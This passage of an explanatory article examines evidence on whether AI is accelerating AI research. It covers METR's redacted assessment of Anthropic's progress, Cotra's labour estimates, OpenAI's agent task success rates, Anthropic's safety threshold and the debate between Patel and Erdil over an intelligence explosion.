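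Toby Ord questions the bend because Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that the line is only about 1.4 times as steep as before if we allow for the jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

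That reply is hard to assess because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed much of it. According to Mowshowitz, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. In a partial outside check, Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

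### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The steeper trend line does not show what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but most of its reasons are redacted. The published evidence includes the finding that training compute did not start growing faster. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their work, and the change began at about the time Claude could first write code on its own for hours. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

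No company does the same research as Anthropic without AI, so there is nothing to compare Anthropic's progress with directly. Smaller trials can compare people working with and without AI, and METR has run some with software developers, but in February METR (2026) reported that the method was losing its validity. The trials were missing the developers who used AI most and the tasks on which developers expected it to help most, so they probably underestimated its effect. METR expects this problem to get worse as models improve.

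Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual speed is not the same as the company's overall speed. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's summary of that survey had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

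Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes a different approach and works backwards from the doubling. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Better models come from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding them, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times as much work. The same assumptions give the following figures for other speed-ups:

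| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Cotra lowers the bottom of the middle range to 4 because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up. She then settles on about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure. But if Ord is right, this agreement means little, because a 1.4-fold speed-up needs only about three times the labour.

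OpenAI's staff seem to value their agents less. OpenAI asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep using coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. This was a hypothetical question at a different company, and losing colleagues is disruptive in itself. But the two surveys' estimates, 1.7 and 12, are too far apart for either to count as a measurement.

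Even if AI caused the whole doubling, a one-time doubling in the pace of progress would make the line on the ECI chart steeper but still straight. An explosion requires a feedback loop in which the better models raise the pace again and the models after them raise it further. METR saw some signs that growth rates had recently risen more, and it saw no bottleneck that looked likely to stop progress within a year. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

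The threshold from Cunningham and colleagues, a gain of about 15% in research effort per ECI point, allows a rough check. Epoch AI measures about 14 points of progress a year, or 28 over two years. If the uplift from AI grew tenfold over those 28 points, each point added about 9% on average. Even a figure as high as Cotra's would therefore fall below the threshold, unless later points add more than earlier ones, which Cunningham and colleagues think they do.

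Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: AI with a higher ECI score does more research labour, the extra labour adds to total research effort, and that effort raises the score. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to think, but has changed his mind only a little about the second, where computing power for experiments could be a bottleneck. He rejects the extreme view that extra labour barely helps, but still finds it plausible that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. He thinks the evidence on an explosion "could still go either way".

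### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than 2x. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97x from the company's private numbers, but METR's uncertainty is too large to tell whether the true figure was above or below 2x.

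On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Considering expected progress makes sense in a safety policy, because precautions take time to prepare. But the statement adds little evidence for a feedback loop, since it is partly a forecast and outsiders cannot see most of the data behind it.

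### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report subtitled "The jagged frontier", gives more detail about individual tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The results varied greatly with the kind of work. Two of the figures below come from an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

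| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25% |

If a project needed one task of each kind and the agents' successes were independent, the agents would finish about 1.4% of projects alone. Raising their success rate to 100% on the first two kinds of task would increase this only to 2.5%, while raising it to 79% on each of the last three would increase it to 28%. Real projects are less rigid, and people can step in when an agent fails, but the example shows why people are still needed when agents already do some of the work well.

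An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An AI classifier judged success, using only tasks with a clear outcome, so these figures also overrepresent work that is easy to specify. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The rise in success rates understates the agents' progress if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and exaggerates it if they have learned not to give agents the tasks they do badly.

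By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though the company's computing power had also grown. Its models' benchmark scores seem to have accelerated less than Anthropic's, although their prediction loss began to fall much faster in 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which uses different benchmarks.

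### Whether the abilities rise together

The gap between 79% and 25% is a difference in levels at one time, so it does not refute the premise that abilities rise together. A pupil can be much better at mathematics than at French and still improve in both every year. Testing the premise requires success rates for the same kinds of task at several dates, or at least for several models.

Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. At a rate of 14 points a year, the 6-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress. These two abilities have therefore stayed fairly close, even though the best model in one field is not the best in the other.

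The gap between benchmarks and real research looks much larger. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. People who know a project work roughly ten times as fast as newcomers, which explains part of the gap. Messier work may account for the remaining factor of three or four.

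Judgment about what to research seems to lag furthest behind. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them on the basis of poor or made-up data, and both finished with more than half their budget unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts. But OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness. They told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, although one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

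As far as anyone can see, the loop depends on a few specific abilities, mainly coding and carrying out experiments, while people still choose most of the research directions. This resembles Chalmers's version more than Bostrom's. It is still unclear whether gains in coding will lead to models with better judgment, and if so, how soon.

### The argument from mathematics

People who expect this to happen soon often point to mathematics. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

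The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, draws the same comparison. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when an upgraded model began solving them one after another. Pachocki notes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and he thinks AI could start finding many of them as soon as 2027.

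Ege Erdil, who helped produce the estimate of research returns from computer chess, expects a longer wait than Patel does. In a debate on 27 November that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. His dates may differ from Patel's partly because they refer to different milestones, since AI could match the best experts in a field years before it does all of the field's work.

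The rest could come from a disagreement about general ability. Patel's argument works only if whatever made AI good at mathematics also makes it good at AI research. But a model can learn from millions of attempts at a proof because a computer can check each one, and no such check exists for whether a research direction is worth a year of work. However, Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks did not rise much faster even as it began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If AI's research judgment improved as sharply, benchmarks might give just as little warning.

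People who agree about ability can still disagree about bottlenecks. AI research depends on experiments in a way that the Navier–Stokes proof did not, so even a machine with perfect judgment would have to wait for results, though it might need fewer attempts. Erdil's chess estimate is also relevant to bottlenecks, because it put the returns to research below the level that an explosion in software alone would need.

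The companies' data should look different depending on whether the obstacle is a lack of general ability or the need to run experiments. If it is general ability, agents will keep failing at certain kinds of work while they improve at others. If it is experiments, agents will eventually succeed at nearly everything, but the supply of chips will still limit the pace of progress. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as the other bottlenecks disappear, but those bottlenecks remain, since agents still fail at three-quarters of the tasks in one category.
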